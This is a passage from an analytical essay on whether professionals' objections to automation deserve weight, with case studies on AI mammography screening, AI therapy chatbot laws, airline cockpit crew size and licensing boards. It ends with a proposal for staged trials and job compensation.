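Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always better. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were still confined to the milk ducts, and doctors can't reliably tell which of those will spread. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They include the cancers that the readers missed and the fastest-growing ones. In the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76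 without, or 82 cases against 93. The 12% difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lång's team had decided in advance to accept the AI if the trial could rule out an increase of 20%, so the AI narrowly passed. Screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other.

PRAIM, a larger German study with a weaker design, supports the same conclusion. Among 463,094 women at 12 sites, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for.

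MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it, so it doesn't show what AI adds where one radiologist reads alone, as in the United States. It used one company's software, most of its radiologists were experienced, and it can't show whether radiologists will stay alert after years of reading with AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists with AI suggestions, some of them false. The most experienced judged about 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong, and the least experienced did much worse. Skills may also fade. After four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy, their doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before, according to a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.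 Radiologists who raise these points have a stake in keeping the second reading, but a screening programme can check the concerns by counting interval cancers every year.

The financial incentive that helped spread the older software still exists. The American imaging chain RadNet, which also owns an AI company, has charged women about $40 for an AI-supported reading. The newer products may well be worth the fee, but an American radiologist's enthusiasm for them is weaker evidence of their value than a Swedish radiologist's willingness to give up nearly half the readings.

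### Therapy by chatbot

The dispute over AI therapy has moved quickly into Abbott's legal arena. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may still use it for administration and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah allowed therapy chatbots if companies tell users that the chatbot is not human and don't sell users' health data. Legislators in other states prepared similar bills for 2026.

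The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the ban, which protects its members' work. The American Psychological Association took a narrower position. It asked federal regulators to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. In a November 2025 advisory, it warned people not to use chatbots in place of qualified care and called for trials. Psychologists also benefit from that warning, but a good chatbot could pass the trials the association called for.

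There is evidence that chatbots can be dangerous. In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues tested how chatbots handled situations that therapists train for. In one test message, a user who had just lost a job asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. A commercial therapy bot expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. Parents have also sued AI companies over their children's suicides. The claims in those lawsuits are allegations, and neither the lawsuits nor the test measures how often chatbots harm users.

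There is also evidence of benefit. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College assigned 210 adults either to Therabot, a chatbot the researchers had built, or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by 51% on average among those using Therabot, more than among those on the waiting list. Staff read the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed at risk. The trial can't show that Therabot matches a therapist because it compared the chatbot only with a waiting list, though a waiting list is what many people have.

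The Illinois ban fits the map's description of a remedy that protects territory, because it names who must do the work and sets no test that a chatbot could pass. A rule requiring proof that a chatbot responds safely to suicidal users, and requiring staff on call, would address the danger more directly. Legislators could reply that chatbots change every few months, so a test result goes out of date, but requiring a new test for each version would solve that problem.

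### How the two methods did

The scoring dates are the FDA's first refusal of Sedasys, the year when computer-aided detection was spreading with Medicare's support, the start of MASAI, and the signing of the Illinois law.

| Dispute and scoring date | Map of control | Score | Reversal test or swap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only anaesthesia professionals may give propofol, February 2010 | Goes further than the harm requires | Right, on evidence from one hospital | No trial against anaesthesia professionals | No answer |
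| Computer-aided detection, 2002 | Nobody objected, so there is no remedy to judge | No answer | Approves the software on the early figures | Wrong |
| Two radiologists must read every mammogram, April 2021 | Goes further than the harm requires | Right | No trial figures yet | No answer |
| Only licensed people may give therapy, August 2025 | Goes further than the harm requires | Too early | No figures against therapists | No answer |

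The map's first "right", on sedation machines, depends on nearly 7,000 healthy patients in Seattle. An anaesthesia professional was in the building whenever the machine was in use, so the verdict doesn't extend to a clinic without one. The second, on reading mammograms, depends on a result that rules out a large increase in interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) but not a small one.

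The swap went wrong because the figures were misleading, not because of status quo bias. A regulator using it in 2002 would have imagined that software had always marked mammograms, seen that Freer and Ulissey found 49 cancers with the software and 41 without it, and refused to give up eight cancers to avoid some extra callbacks. The lawyers' confidence in their keyword searches would have misled a regulator in 1984 in much the same way.

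## Test on aviation: from four in the cockpit to the single-pilot proposal

In the late 1950s several American airlines put four men in the cockpits of their new jets, although one of the four had nothing to do. Airlines now fly with two pilots, plus relief pilots on long flights, and aircraft makers would like to let one of the two sleep while the other flies alone. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, fought to keep a third person in the cockpit in the 1970s and is now fighting to keep the second. Its members' jobs were at stake both times. An official inquiry found against the union in 1981, but in 2025 another reached much the same conclusion as the pilots, so the two disputes are a good test of how much weight motive deserves as evidence.

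### The 80,000-pound rule

The airlines, not the pilots, were the first to object over crew size. Federal rules once required only one pilot, according to FAA (1981), the first half of a history by Nick Komons, historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator. In 1930 word spread that the government would require a copilot on three-engined airliners. An executive of Colonial Airways, whose planes were carrying about seven passengers a trip, called the cost of such a large crew "an economic absurdity". The government withdrew the proposal, but a year later it required a copilot on larger aircraft.

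After the Second World War, pilots asked for a flight engineer on the new four-engined airliners and supported the request with a count of the items that needed a pilot's attention. The two-engined DC-3 had 188 and the DC-6 had 445. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but its flight engineer looked after 395 of them, leaving the pilots 234. Anyone could check the count, though it didn't measure how often a pilot had to attend to each item.

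A run of crashes in 1947 led President Truman to appoint a board of inquiry. In April 1948 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. According to Komons, none of the crashes had been caused by the lack of an engineer. Most involved the DC-4, which weighed 73,000 pounds and so was exempt. The rule did cover the DC-6, although its cockpit had no place for an engineer. American Airlines protested that an engineer would have nothing to do there. The Board replied that he could keep a lookout from the spare seat, although it had made the rule to relieve pilots of mechanical work.

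A regulator could have run a reversal test on the threshold. A limit of 70,000 pounds would have covered the aircraft that kept crashing, so the Board owed an explanation for choosing 80,000. Komons suspects that the Board wanted to spare the airlines the expense. He had some reason to be hard on the rule, since he worked for the agency that later scrapped it, but the aircraft weights are easy to check.

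### Two unions and one seat

The Board didn't say whether a flight engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Eight airlines chose mechanics, four chose pilots and United used both. ALPA refused to admit the mechanics, and most of them joined a rival, the Flight Engineers' International Association. At one airline, a pilot recalled, relations got so bad that crews chalked lines on the cockpit floor to mark who was responsible for what.

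In 1956, just before the big jets arrived, ALPA opened its membership to flight engineers and resolved that a qualified pilot must fill every crew position on a jet. Pilots had reason to fear for their jobs, because a Boeing 707 could do the work of five DC-6s with no more pilots than one DC-6 needed. The union argued that a crew couldn't coordinate properly with a non-pilot among them, and that a third pilot could replace one who fell ill. In Abbott's terms, two neighbouring occupations were contesting jurisdiction over one seat. ALPA's policy reserved that seat for pilots and set no test that a mechanic could pass, even one who had learned to fly the aircraft.

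American Airlines had already promised the seat to its mechanics. It couldn't afford a strike that would leave its expensive new jets idle, so it signed with ALPA as well and carried a fourth man. Other airlines did the same. The fourth man sat in the observer's seat on full pay, and people in the industry called him the "featherbird". Getting rid of him took nearly six years of disputes and a presidential commission. ALPA members crossed the engineers' picket lines and took their seats, and by the end ALPA held the third seat at all but four U.S. airlines. Komons mentions nobody who defended the fourth man as a safety measure.

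### Three pilots in a cockpit built for two

In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight limit and began setting the crew size for each new type of aircraft according to the crew's workload. FAA (1981), the second half of Komons's history, reports that the agency approved the DC-9 and the British BAC-111 for two pilots without much controversy.

ALPA then adopted a policy that every new type of jet must have three pilots, regardless of how its cockpit was designed. Komons dates the policy to November 1966, but the union's own history gives a different date. The immediate target was the Boeing 737. Arbitrators put a third pilot on 737s at several airlines, but the only available seat was a spare one reserved for government inspectors. An inspector could need it without notice, so no airline could give the third pilot essential duties.

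Piedmont's pilots gave up the third man in the cockpit for higher pay and shorter hours, and Frontier's made a similar bargain in 1976. Wien's pilots held out through a 21-month strike before accepting two-man crews. Piedmont's pilots would hardly have traded away a safeguard they thought their own lives depended on, so their bargain suggests they thought the third man added little to safety.

DC-9 pilots led a revolt inside ALPA in 1974, when the union's board of directors overturned a ruling that a longer DC-9 needed three pilots. A third seat would have meant more jobs for pilots, so their revolt looks like testimony against their own interest. But they were used to flying the DC-9 in pairs, so familiarity may explain their view just as well as experience does. The same board decided that any jet approved after the start of 1975 would need three pilots, whether its design was new or a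 stretched version of an older one.

The dispute peaked after the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a still longer version of the DC-9, for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA argued that three pilots were safer, not that two were unsafe. Its president, J. J. O'Donnell, compared the third pilot to an aircraft's backup systems and argued that "redundancy provides a higher margin of safety". By one estimate, a third pilot cost $200,000 a year for each aircraft. ALPA threatened a one-day national stoppage, President Reagan appointed a task force, and the union promised in advance to accept its verdict.

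### What the task force counted

McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the new jets. John McLucas had once run the FAA, whose decision he was reviewing, and his colleagues came from NASA and the Air Force. They held ten days of hearings and rode in cockpits. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981) says it would be a mistake to see one side as concerned only with job security or the other as concerned only with profit.

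They then compiled their own list of 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a crew member's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accidents, 1971 to 1980 | Two in the crew | Three in the crew |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
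| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

An airline could quote the second row and a pilots' union the fourth. The rows favor different crew sizes because three-person crews flew longer trips. Dividing one rate by the other gives an average flight of about 55 minutes for two-person crews and 1 hour 48 minutes for three-person crews. Most accidents happen near airports, so McLucas and his colleagues thought departures were the better measure. Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747.

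McLucas and colleagues concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews, which goes a little further than the figures support. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40% above it. The task force could rule out a large safety benefit from the third person, but not a modest one.

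Both sides had grouped their data to suit their case. Boeing compared all two-crew jets with all three-crew jets worldwide and reported that two-crew jets did better in every category. ALPA objected that the three-crew group included wide-bodied jets, which had more accidents. It then added several propeller-driven types to the two-crew group, and three-person crews did better on short and medium routes. Those propeller aircraft had significantly more crew-related accidents than the two-crew jets. The task force had no serious objection to Boeing's data, but it accepted neither side's conclusion.

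The FAA's own figures also needed correcting. In 1978 it had reported that two-crew jets had a significantly lower accident rate, after excluding accidents in which the crew could not have played a part. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria consistently, it removed another 50 accidents and the advantage disappeared.

ALPA also relied on a study it did with United Airlines, in which the third crew member on a 737 spotted other aircraft sooner and more often than the two pilots did. The task force dismissed the study because everyone in those cockpits had an interest in the result. It was fair to consider motive here, because the crews produced the evidence themselves by deciding how hard to look for other aircraft.

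Some of the evidence favoured the union. In a voluntary reporting scheme, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. The task force also examined near misses reported by three-person crews who had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it. The third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of these cases, about the share expected if all three were looking out equally. But nobody had verified the reports, and the task force often had to infer the size of the crew.

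Pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews tended to think they were. Status quo bias explains this difference and self-interest doesn't, because a third seat would have created jobs for both groups.

The July 1981 report concluded that safety didn't justify a third crew member. It treated many of ALPA's complaints as serious but proposed other remedies, including collision-avoidance equipment, fewer distractions in the cockpit, and training to recognise the less obvious signs that a colleague is becoming ill. In August the pilots at United, who had led the opposition, ratified a contract that allowed two-pilot crews on the 737. One of their union officials said the extra pilot had put the airline at a competitive disadvantage. So economic interest helped end the pilots' objection, and it had probably contributed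 to it in the first place.

### The record since 1981

Boeing dropped the flight engineer even from the 747 when it introduced the 747-400 in 1989. Two-pilot jets have had a very good safety record since then. Between August 2006 and January 2025, no passenger jet flown by an American airline had an accident that killed more than one person.

This doesn't show that a third pilot would have been useless. Collision warnings, better engines and better training arrived in the same decades, and airlines retired most of the three-crew jets that could have served as a comparison. In October 2018 an off-duty pilot in the spare seat of a Lion Air 737 MAX reportedly helped the crew shut off a faulty system that kept pushing the nose down. The next day, with nobody in that seat, the same fault recurred and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In 1972 an Eastern Air Lines jet flew into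 the Everglades while its crew of three and a maintenance specialist were all dealing with a landing-gear light. These cases show that an extra person can help or can be distracted along with the others, but they don't show how often either happens.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Aircraft makers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about two ideas. In *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCOs), one of the two pilots would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In *single-pilot operations* (SiPOs), one pilot would fly the whole trip. EASA commissioned a study from aerospace centres in the Netherlands and Germany. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the study's conclusions on the first idea. The researchers used earlier literature, interviews, a large survey and two flight-simulator experiments, and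 concluded that nobody can currently show that eMCOs would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout.

One of their reasons was that a pilot may fall ill. In one simulation, a colleague in the next seat took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Sensors that track the eyes, heart or brain aren't yet as reliable as a colleague, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired. Software that looks for unusual control inputs would be slow to notice, because a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time during the cruise.

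A sleeping pilot is a poor substitute for one who is awake. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the experiments, the woken pilot was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most crews found this rule hard to follow. An emergency may not last that long. In 2009 an Air France jet hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected in the cruise. The captain, who had gone to rest, was back in the cockpit within about two minutes but couldn't work out what was happening in time.

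Pilots also catch one another's mistakes. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected this until the other pilot returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for two hours or more, and healthy pilots need a break a little more than every two hours on average.

The sleep experiment gave the makers some support. Crews whose rest was cut short handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. But few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

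Rutten and colleagues noted several times that they couldn't estimate how well the new cockpit systems would support a pilot flying alone, because the makers hadn't provided details. A shrewd regulator might treat the missing details as a bad sign, though the makers may not have finished the systems yet. Either way, the makers are asking for the change and can supply the evidence when they have it.

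EASA adds that its conclusion applies to present cockpits and within the limits of the research. It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots, and to prove its benefits in ordinary two-pilot flying before anyone considers removing a pilot. That condition closely matches the alleged harm, and a good enough cockpit could meet it.

### Interests in Europe

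Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that the crew can take turns resting, and the makers' idea could let two pilots fly some of those routes. But Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. A regulator should therefore ask the makers whether they intend to request that change too, since it would raise its own questions about fatigue.

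EASA has an interest in avoiding controversy. Ferraiuolo's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (2025) says that the study consulted Airbus, Embraer and Dassault, the airlines' trade association and the pilots' federations. As criticism grew, EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their website, and they stayed off social media and away from conferences. EASA did publish the results, which matters more than the limited publicity.

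Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 before the study had finished. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which develops advanced cockpit automation, to stay at the research stage for some years. Work on cockpit software continues, however. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports demonstrations of AI systems in Cologne in September 2026, while EASA prepared requirements for particular uses. The finding that no machine can yet replace a second pilot's checks dates from mid-2025 and needs retesting as these systems improve.

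The unions are already acting ahead of 2030. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, saying that "one pilot means no backup". In 1980 ALPA argued only about safety. The new campaign is more open about jobs, and ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* warns: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." The campaign is therefore making a claim about distribution as well as one about performance, and the distribution claim needs a separate answer.

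### How many pilots are enough?

The reversal test suits cockpit crew size because the number can go up or down, although only in whole steps. In 1980 ALPA rejected a crew of two but wasn't asking for four. O'Donnell's redundancy argument would have supported a fourth pilot as readily as a third, so the union owed an explanation of why three was best.

The union had an argument for a third crew member in older cockpits, where he had his own panel to run, but in the 737 and the DC-9-80 he had none. The union could still say that each extra pilot is a backup for the others, but each additional backup adds much less safety than the one before. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, pilots fall ill independently of one another, and airlines fly 40 million flights a year, roughly the present number worldwide.

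| Pilots | Chance that nobody can fly | How often it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100,000 | 400 flights a year |
| Two | 1 in 10 billion | One flight in 250 years |
| Three | 1 in a million billion | One flight in 25 million years |

O'Donnell was right that a third pilot reduces the risk, but by this estimate two pilots had already removed almost all of it. Pilots don't always become incapacitated independently. In 2005 a Greek-Cypriot airliner failed to pressurise and both pilots lost consciousness. If something like this disabled everyone in the cockpit on one flight in 100 million, it would happen about twice in five years, however many pilots were there. A second pilot would still cut the number of flights left without a pilot able to fly from about 400 a year to less than one, and a third would barely change it.

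People who defend two pilots today also have to explain why two is the right number, since they reject one and aren't campaigning for three on short flights. They have a good answer in the table. The second pilot is the first backup and the first person able to catch a mistake, so going from two to one removes a safeguard that going from three to two only weakened. In that sense it is a different kind of change.

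Nelson's phrase is exactly right for an aircraft with a single pilot on board, where no second pilot could take the controls. It overstates the case against the makers' first idea, because a second pilot would still be on board, asleep. Getting a capable second pilot to the controls could then take more than half an hour, compared with seconds today. Makers could shorten the delay, for example with shorter rests or better detection of illness, and a regulator could measure whether they had.

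Two-pilot flying already includes some time alone, which objectors should account for. European rules let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, and pilots leave to use the toilet. On a Lufthansa flight in 2024, the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and for about ten minutes only the autopilot was flying the aircraft. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing 150 people. Objectors can reasonably reply that these periods are short and that aircraft makers want to lengthen them, but they then concede that the amount of time alone is what matters and that a limit has to be set somewhere.

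The backup isn't always awake, even with both pilots seated. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, questioned some 7,200 pilots. Nearly 77% had experienced a microsleep in the cockpit in the previous four weeks, according to Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*. The association has an interest in the answer, and tired pilots may be more willing to respond. The unions can use the figure to argue that a lone pilot might doze off, and the makers can use it to argue for planned rest, but Rutten and colleagues couldn't say whether their idea would leave pilots better rested.

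The makers escape the reversal test because they want change in only one direction. A regulator can still ask why they would keep one pilot rather than none. If they answer that a human must be there to deal with surprises, they need to say who or what would deal with that pilot's unexpected collapse.

The incumbent swap leads to different conclusions in the two disputes. If two pilots had always flown the DC-9-80, hardly anyone would have paid $200,000 a year per aircraft to add a third, given the accident rates of the 1970s. If one pilot had always flown alone during cruise, it would look attractive to add a second who could notice a stroke in 90 seconds and correct a wrong choice of airport.

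The FAA recently made this change. Myo Min Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*, reports that from 29 September 2026 the FAA required two pilots on some Cessna Citation business jets that one pilot had been allowed to fly. The exemption had lasted 40 years and covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). So the FAA, at least, wasn't defending the existing number of pilots. But the makers designed those aircraft for two pilots, long before the automation that Airbus has in mind, so the decision is weak evidence about future airliners.

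### The same interest, different findings

Pilots stood to lose jobs in both disputes, airlines hoped to save on wages, and manufacturers wanted to sell aircraft that were cheaper to fly. A regulator who dismissed the union because of its stake would have been right in 1980 and, on present evidence, wrong in 2025, while one who always trusted the pilots would have had the reverse result. Since the pilots had a stake in both disputes, that stake can't distinguish a good objection from a bad one.

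By 1981 two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures in American jets, whereas no airline has comparable experience of flying passengers across an ocean with one pilot awake. The two inquiries also asked different questions. The task force asked whether a third person would make flying safer, and the European researchers asked whether one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two. If the task force had demanded proof that two were as safe as three, its 74 accidents would have been too few to provide it. The outcomes therefore differed partly because the inquiries placed the burden of proof differently. The heavier burden in Europe seems reasonable, given how little anyone has tried the idea.

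Accidents are too rare for a trial to fill the gap by counting them. Even if flying alone made crew-related accidents ten times as common as they were in the 1970s, 10,000 trial flights would most likely pass without one. EASA would learn more by recording missed checks, wrong selections and how long it takes anyone to notice an unresponsive pilot.

The parties' motives did help the 1981 task force decide what to examine. They gave it reason to check how Boeing and ALPA had grouped their aircraft and who had made the observations in the United study. Those checks found faults, and it was the faults rather than the motives that weakened the evidence.

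### Scores for aviation

The scoring dates are April 1948 (the weight rule), August 1980 (the approval of the DC-9-80), and January 2025 (after EASA postponed its decision but before the study's results came out).

| Dispute and scoring date | Map of control | Score | Reversal test or swap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flight engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds, April 1948 | Misses the harm, because it exempts the DC-4 | Right | The Board owes a reason for not choosing 70,000 | Right |
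| Three pilots on every new jet, August 1980 | Goes further than the harm requires | Right | ALPA can't explain why not four | Right |
| Two pilots at the controls throughout the cruise, January 2025 | Fits the harm in present cockpits, but goes too far as a permanent rule | Right on present cockpits, too early on the rest | Objectors can explain why two | Right so far |

The swap was less conclusive in 1980 than the table suggests. Regulators then had the FAA's faulty study and Boeing's early results, and both parties were producing their own counts. Running the swap on crew-related accidents per flight hour would have favored keeping the third pilot, because that rate was lower for three-person crews. The reversal test could be run without accident figures because it required only the question about a fourth pilot.

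The 1948 row relies heavily on Komons. The fight between ALPA and the flight engineers has no row, because nobody seems to have compared crews with a mechanic in the third seat to crews with a pilot there. The 2025 scores are based on simulators and expert judgement, so EASA's decision, due in 2030, could still change them.

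## Setting up a decision that neither side controls

Even after this analysis, the lift regulator may not know whether the box is safe. But it can set up the decision so that neither the union nor the owners control it, and so that somebody notices and corrects any mistake.

### Who decides

Inspectors know more about lifts than anyone else, so the city might let a board of inspectors rule on the box. American states regulate most licensed occupations this way. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes a "grand bargain" in which a profession avoids government interference in return for regulating itself in the public interest. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, counted 1,790 state licensing boards and found that the law requires 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of licensed practitioners. Many boards also have public members, but she found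 that some couldn't vote and some public seats stayed empty for long periods. Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against such arrangements, reports in *Report shows special interests dominate licensing board nominations* that in 23 states a trade association in effect nominates members of at least one board.

A board like this may use its power against rivals. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists. After dentists complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop, although state law didn't specify that whitening was dentistry. The letters often warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the recipients stopped. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as unfair competition, and the board replied that antitrust law didn't apply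 to it because it was a state agency.

In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the board. If people who compete in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. An unused power to review decisions isn't enough, and the supervisor can't compete in the same market.

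The Court was concerned that people in a market may confuse their own interests with the state's policy, but it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. A stake in the outcome is therefore a much better reason to keep someone from making the decision than to disbelieve their testimony.

The ruling doesn't forbid boards of practitioners or show whether the cheaper whitening was safe. According to Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine*, Justice Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency and "that is the end of the matter". Two years after the ruling, Allensworth wrote that few states even arguably supervised their boards.

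The city could instead give the decision to a general regulator whose staff have never worked as lift inspectors. They have no inspection jobs to protect, but they depend on the manufacturer to explain its software, and some may hope to work for it later. The pressure on them also changes after approval, because if the box replaces 200 of the union's 300 members, the union will have less money for campaigning and the manufacturer will have more. To avoid capture by the manufacturer, the regulator can apply the Supreme Court's condition to both sides, so that nobody who consults for the manufacturer rules on the box. It can also employ a few inspectors to check lifts at random.

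A temporary panel, like the 1981 task force on airline crews, has no continuing relationship with either side. But it disbands after reporting, so somebody else has to notice if it was wrong. The city could use a panel for the first decision and the regulator's staff for the follow-up.

### What independent reviewers have achieved

Some American states examine a proposed licence before the legislature votes on it, a process called sunrise review. *Too Many Licenses?* (Sanchez, Smith Pohl and Knepper, 2022) covers 494 such reviews from 15 states between 1985 and 2017. Trade and professional associations prompted at least 83% of them, and consumer advocates 4%. The reviewers declined to recommend a licence in about 80% of cases, and in 54% they saw no need for any new regulation.

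Legislatures enacted 73% of the requested licences when reviewers recommended one and 36% when reviewers wanted no new regulation. The reviews may have influenced legislators, or legislators may have reached similar conclusions on their own. Any influence also seems to fade. Legislatures created 84 licences that reviewers hadn't recommended, on average about eight years after the review, and some occupations applied to the same state as many as five times. Among requests reviewed more than once, reviewers saw no need for regulation in 76% of the earlier reviews but only 48% of the final ones. Part of that drop comes from selection, because an occupation that won its licence the first time had no reason to return.

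Sanchez and colleagues didn't compare these states with states that hold no reviews, and their publisher, the Institute for Justice, challenges licensing rules in court. But state reviewers wrote the reports, and other people can check the count.

The reviewers' independence seems to matter. Hawaii uses an auditor who serves an eight-year term and can be removed only for cause. Colorado uses permanent analysts, who have more than ten months for each review. Reviewers in both states recommended new licences in fewer than one review in ten. In Arizona, committees of legislators conducted the reviews in their own meetings and recommended a licence in 61% of reviews. This may be partly because Arizona reviewed only health occupations, for which reviewers elsewhere also recommended licences more often. But its reports consisted of just a cover page and attachments.

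The more rigorous reviewers asked whether there was documented evidence of substantial harm, how the costs compared with the benefits, and which remedy would restrict people least. The last two questions suit a dispute over automation, but the first doesn't, because a new machine has no record of harm and a regulator who insisted on one would approve everything. Evidence about harm has to come from a trial instead.

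### What each side discloses

Before the trial, both sides should say who pays their experts, what they stand to gain or lose, and what data they hold. Besides the box's records and the inspectors' logs, the owners would disclose their expected savings and any trials they abandoned, and the union would disclose how many jobs are at stake. The opinion piece that CLEAR summarised would similarly require organisations that offer professional advice through AI to identify conflicts of interest and disclose their systems' limits.

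If everything is published, the box's records may reveal how the manufacturer designed it, and the logs may show which inspector missed which fault. That would give inspectors a reason to write less down. An auditor whom both sides accept could hold the files, remove names and designs, and publish the rest.

### What both sides agree on beforehand

Both sides should agree on the measure, the threshold and the size of the trial before the first box is installed. Suppose that, with monthly visits, 5% of lifts each year have a dangerous fault that goes unrepaired for more than a week. The city puts boxes on 200 lifts and keeps monthly visits on another 200. The owners propose that the box pass if the trial finds no statistically significant difference. A box that raised the figure from 5% to 8% would pass about three times in four, because a trial this small seldom detects a difference of that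 size.

The union would instead require the owners to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the box adds no more than two percentage points. A box exactly as good as monthly visits would fail this test about six times in seven. Each side can therefore get the verdict it wants by choosing the threshold and keeping the trial small. With about 1,900 lifts in each group, an equally good box would pass the union's test about four times in five, and the worse box would almost never pass. A city without 3,800 lifts available could run a joint trial with other cities.

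Both sides should also promise to accept the result, as the pilots' union did in 1981. The promise should include an exception for unforeseen dangers, and a neutral party should judge whether it applies. Without a neutral judge, the losing side could reject the result by claiming to have found such a danger.

### Approving the box in stages

Serious lift injuries are so rare that watching 4,000 lifts for three years might reveal only one. Approval therefore has to come in stages, with the regulator still collecting evidence at each stage. The city might first fit 400 boxes and keep the monthly visits, so that inspectors find what the boxes miss. It could then cut the visits to six a year, and later to two, if late repairs stay below the agreed limit. Owners, mechanics and inspectors would report every dangerous fault within a day. Reports include only what somebody notices, as did the complaint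 figures in Utah's experiment with legal services, so the regulator should also inspect a random sample of lifts.

The permission should expire on a fixed date unless the owners supply the agreed evidence. The restrictions on Sedasys stayed in place because the studies that could have lifted them ended early, so the rule that protects incumbents should also have an expiry date. If monthly visits continue while evidence is missing, the union gains from delaying the trial, and if the two-visit schedule continues, the owners gain from delaying it.

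Expiry dates have drawbacks. Owners may not buy equipment they might have to remove in three years. The city also can't return to monthly visits if the inspectors have found other work, so it would have to keep enough of them employed to restore the old schedule.

### Paying for lost jobs on the West Coast docks

An inspector may still lose her job to a box that passes every test. If nobody deals with that loss separately, her union has a reason to present its concern about the job as a doubt about cables. Dock employers and dockworkers on the American West Coast tried to separate the two issues in October 1960.

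The union's rules created extra work. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to touch the pier and be moved to another pallet before it could go aboard. Each hold was assigned eight men, four of whom rested while the other four worked. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union informally decided in 1957 to let employers buy out these rules as if they were the men's property.

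The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to stop the double handling, put as few as four men in a hold, lift heavier loads where methods had changed, and bring in machines. In return, they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed fully registered men a minimum weekly wage if the changes reduced their hours, but not if a decline in trade did. It also paid for early retirement and for death and disability benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) records that the settlement prohibited layoffs caused by automation.

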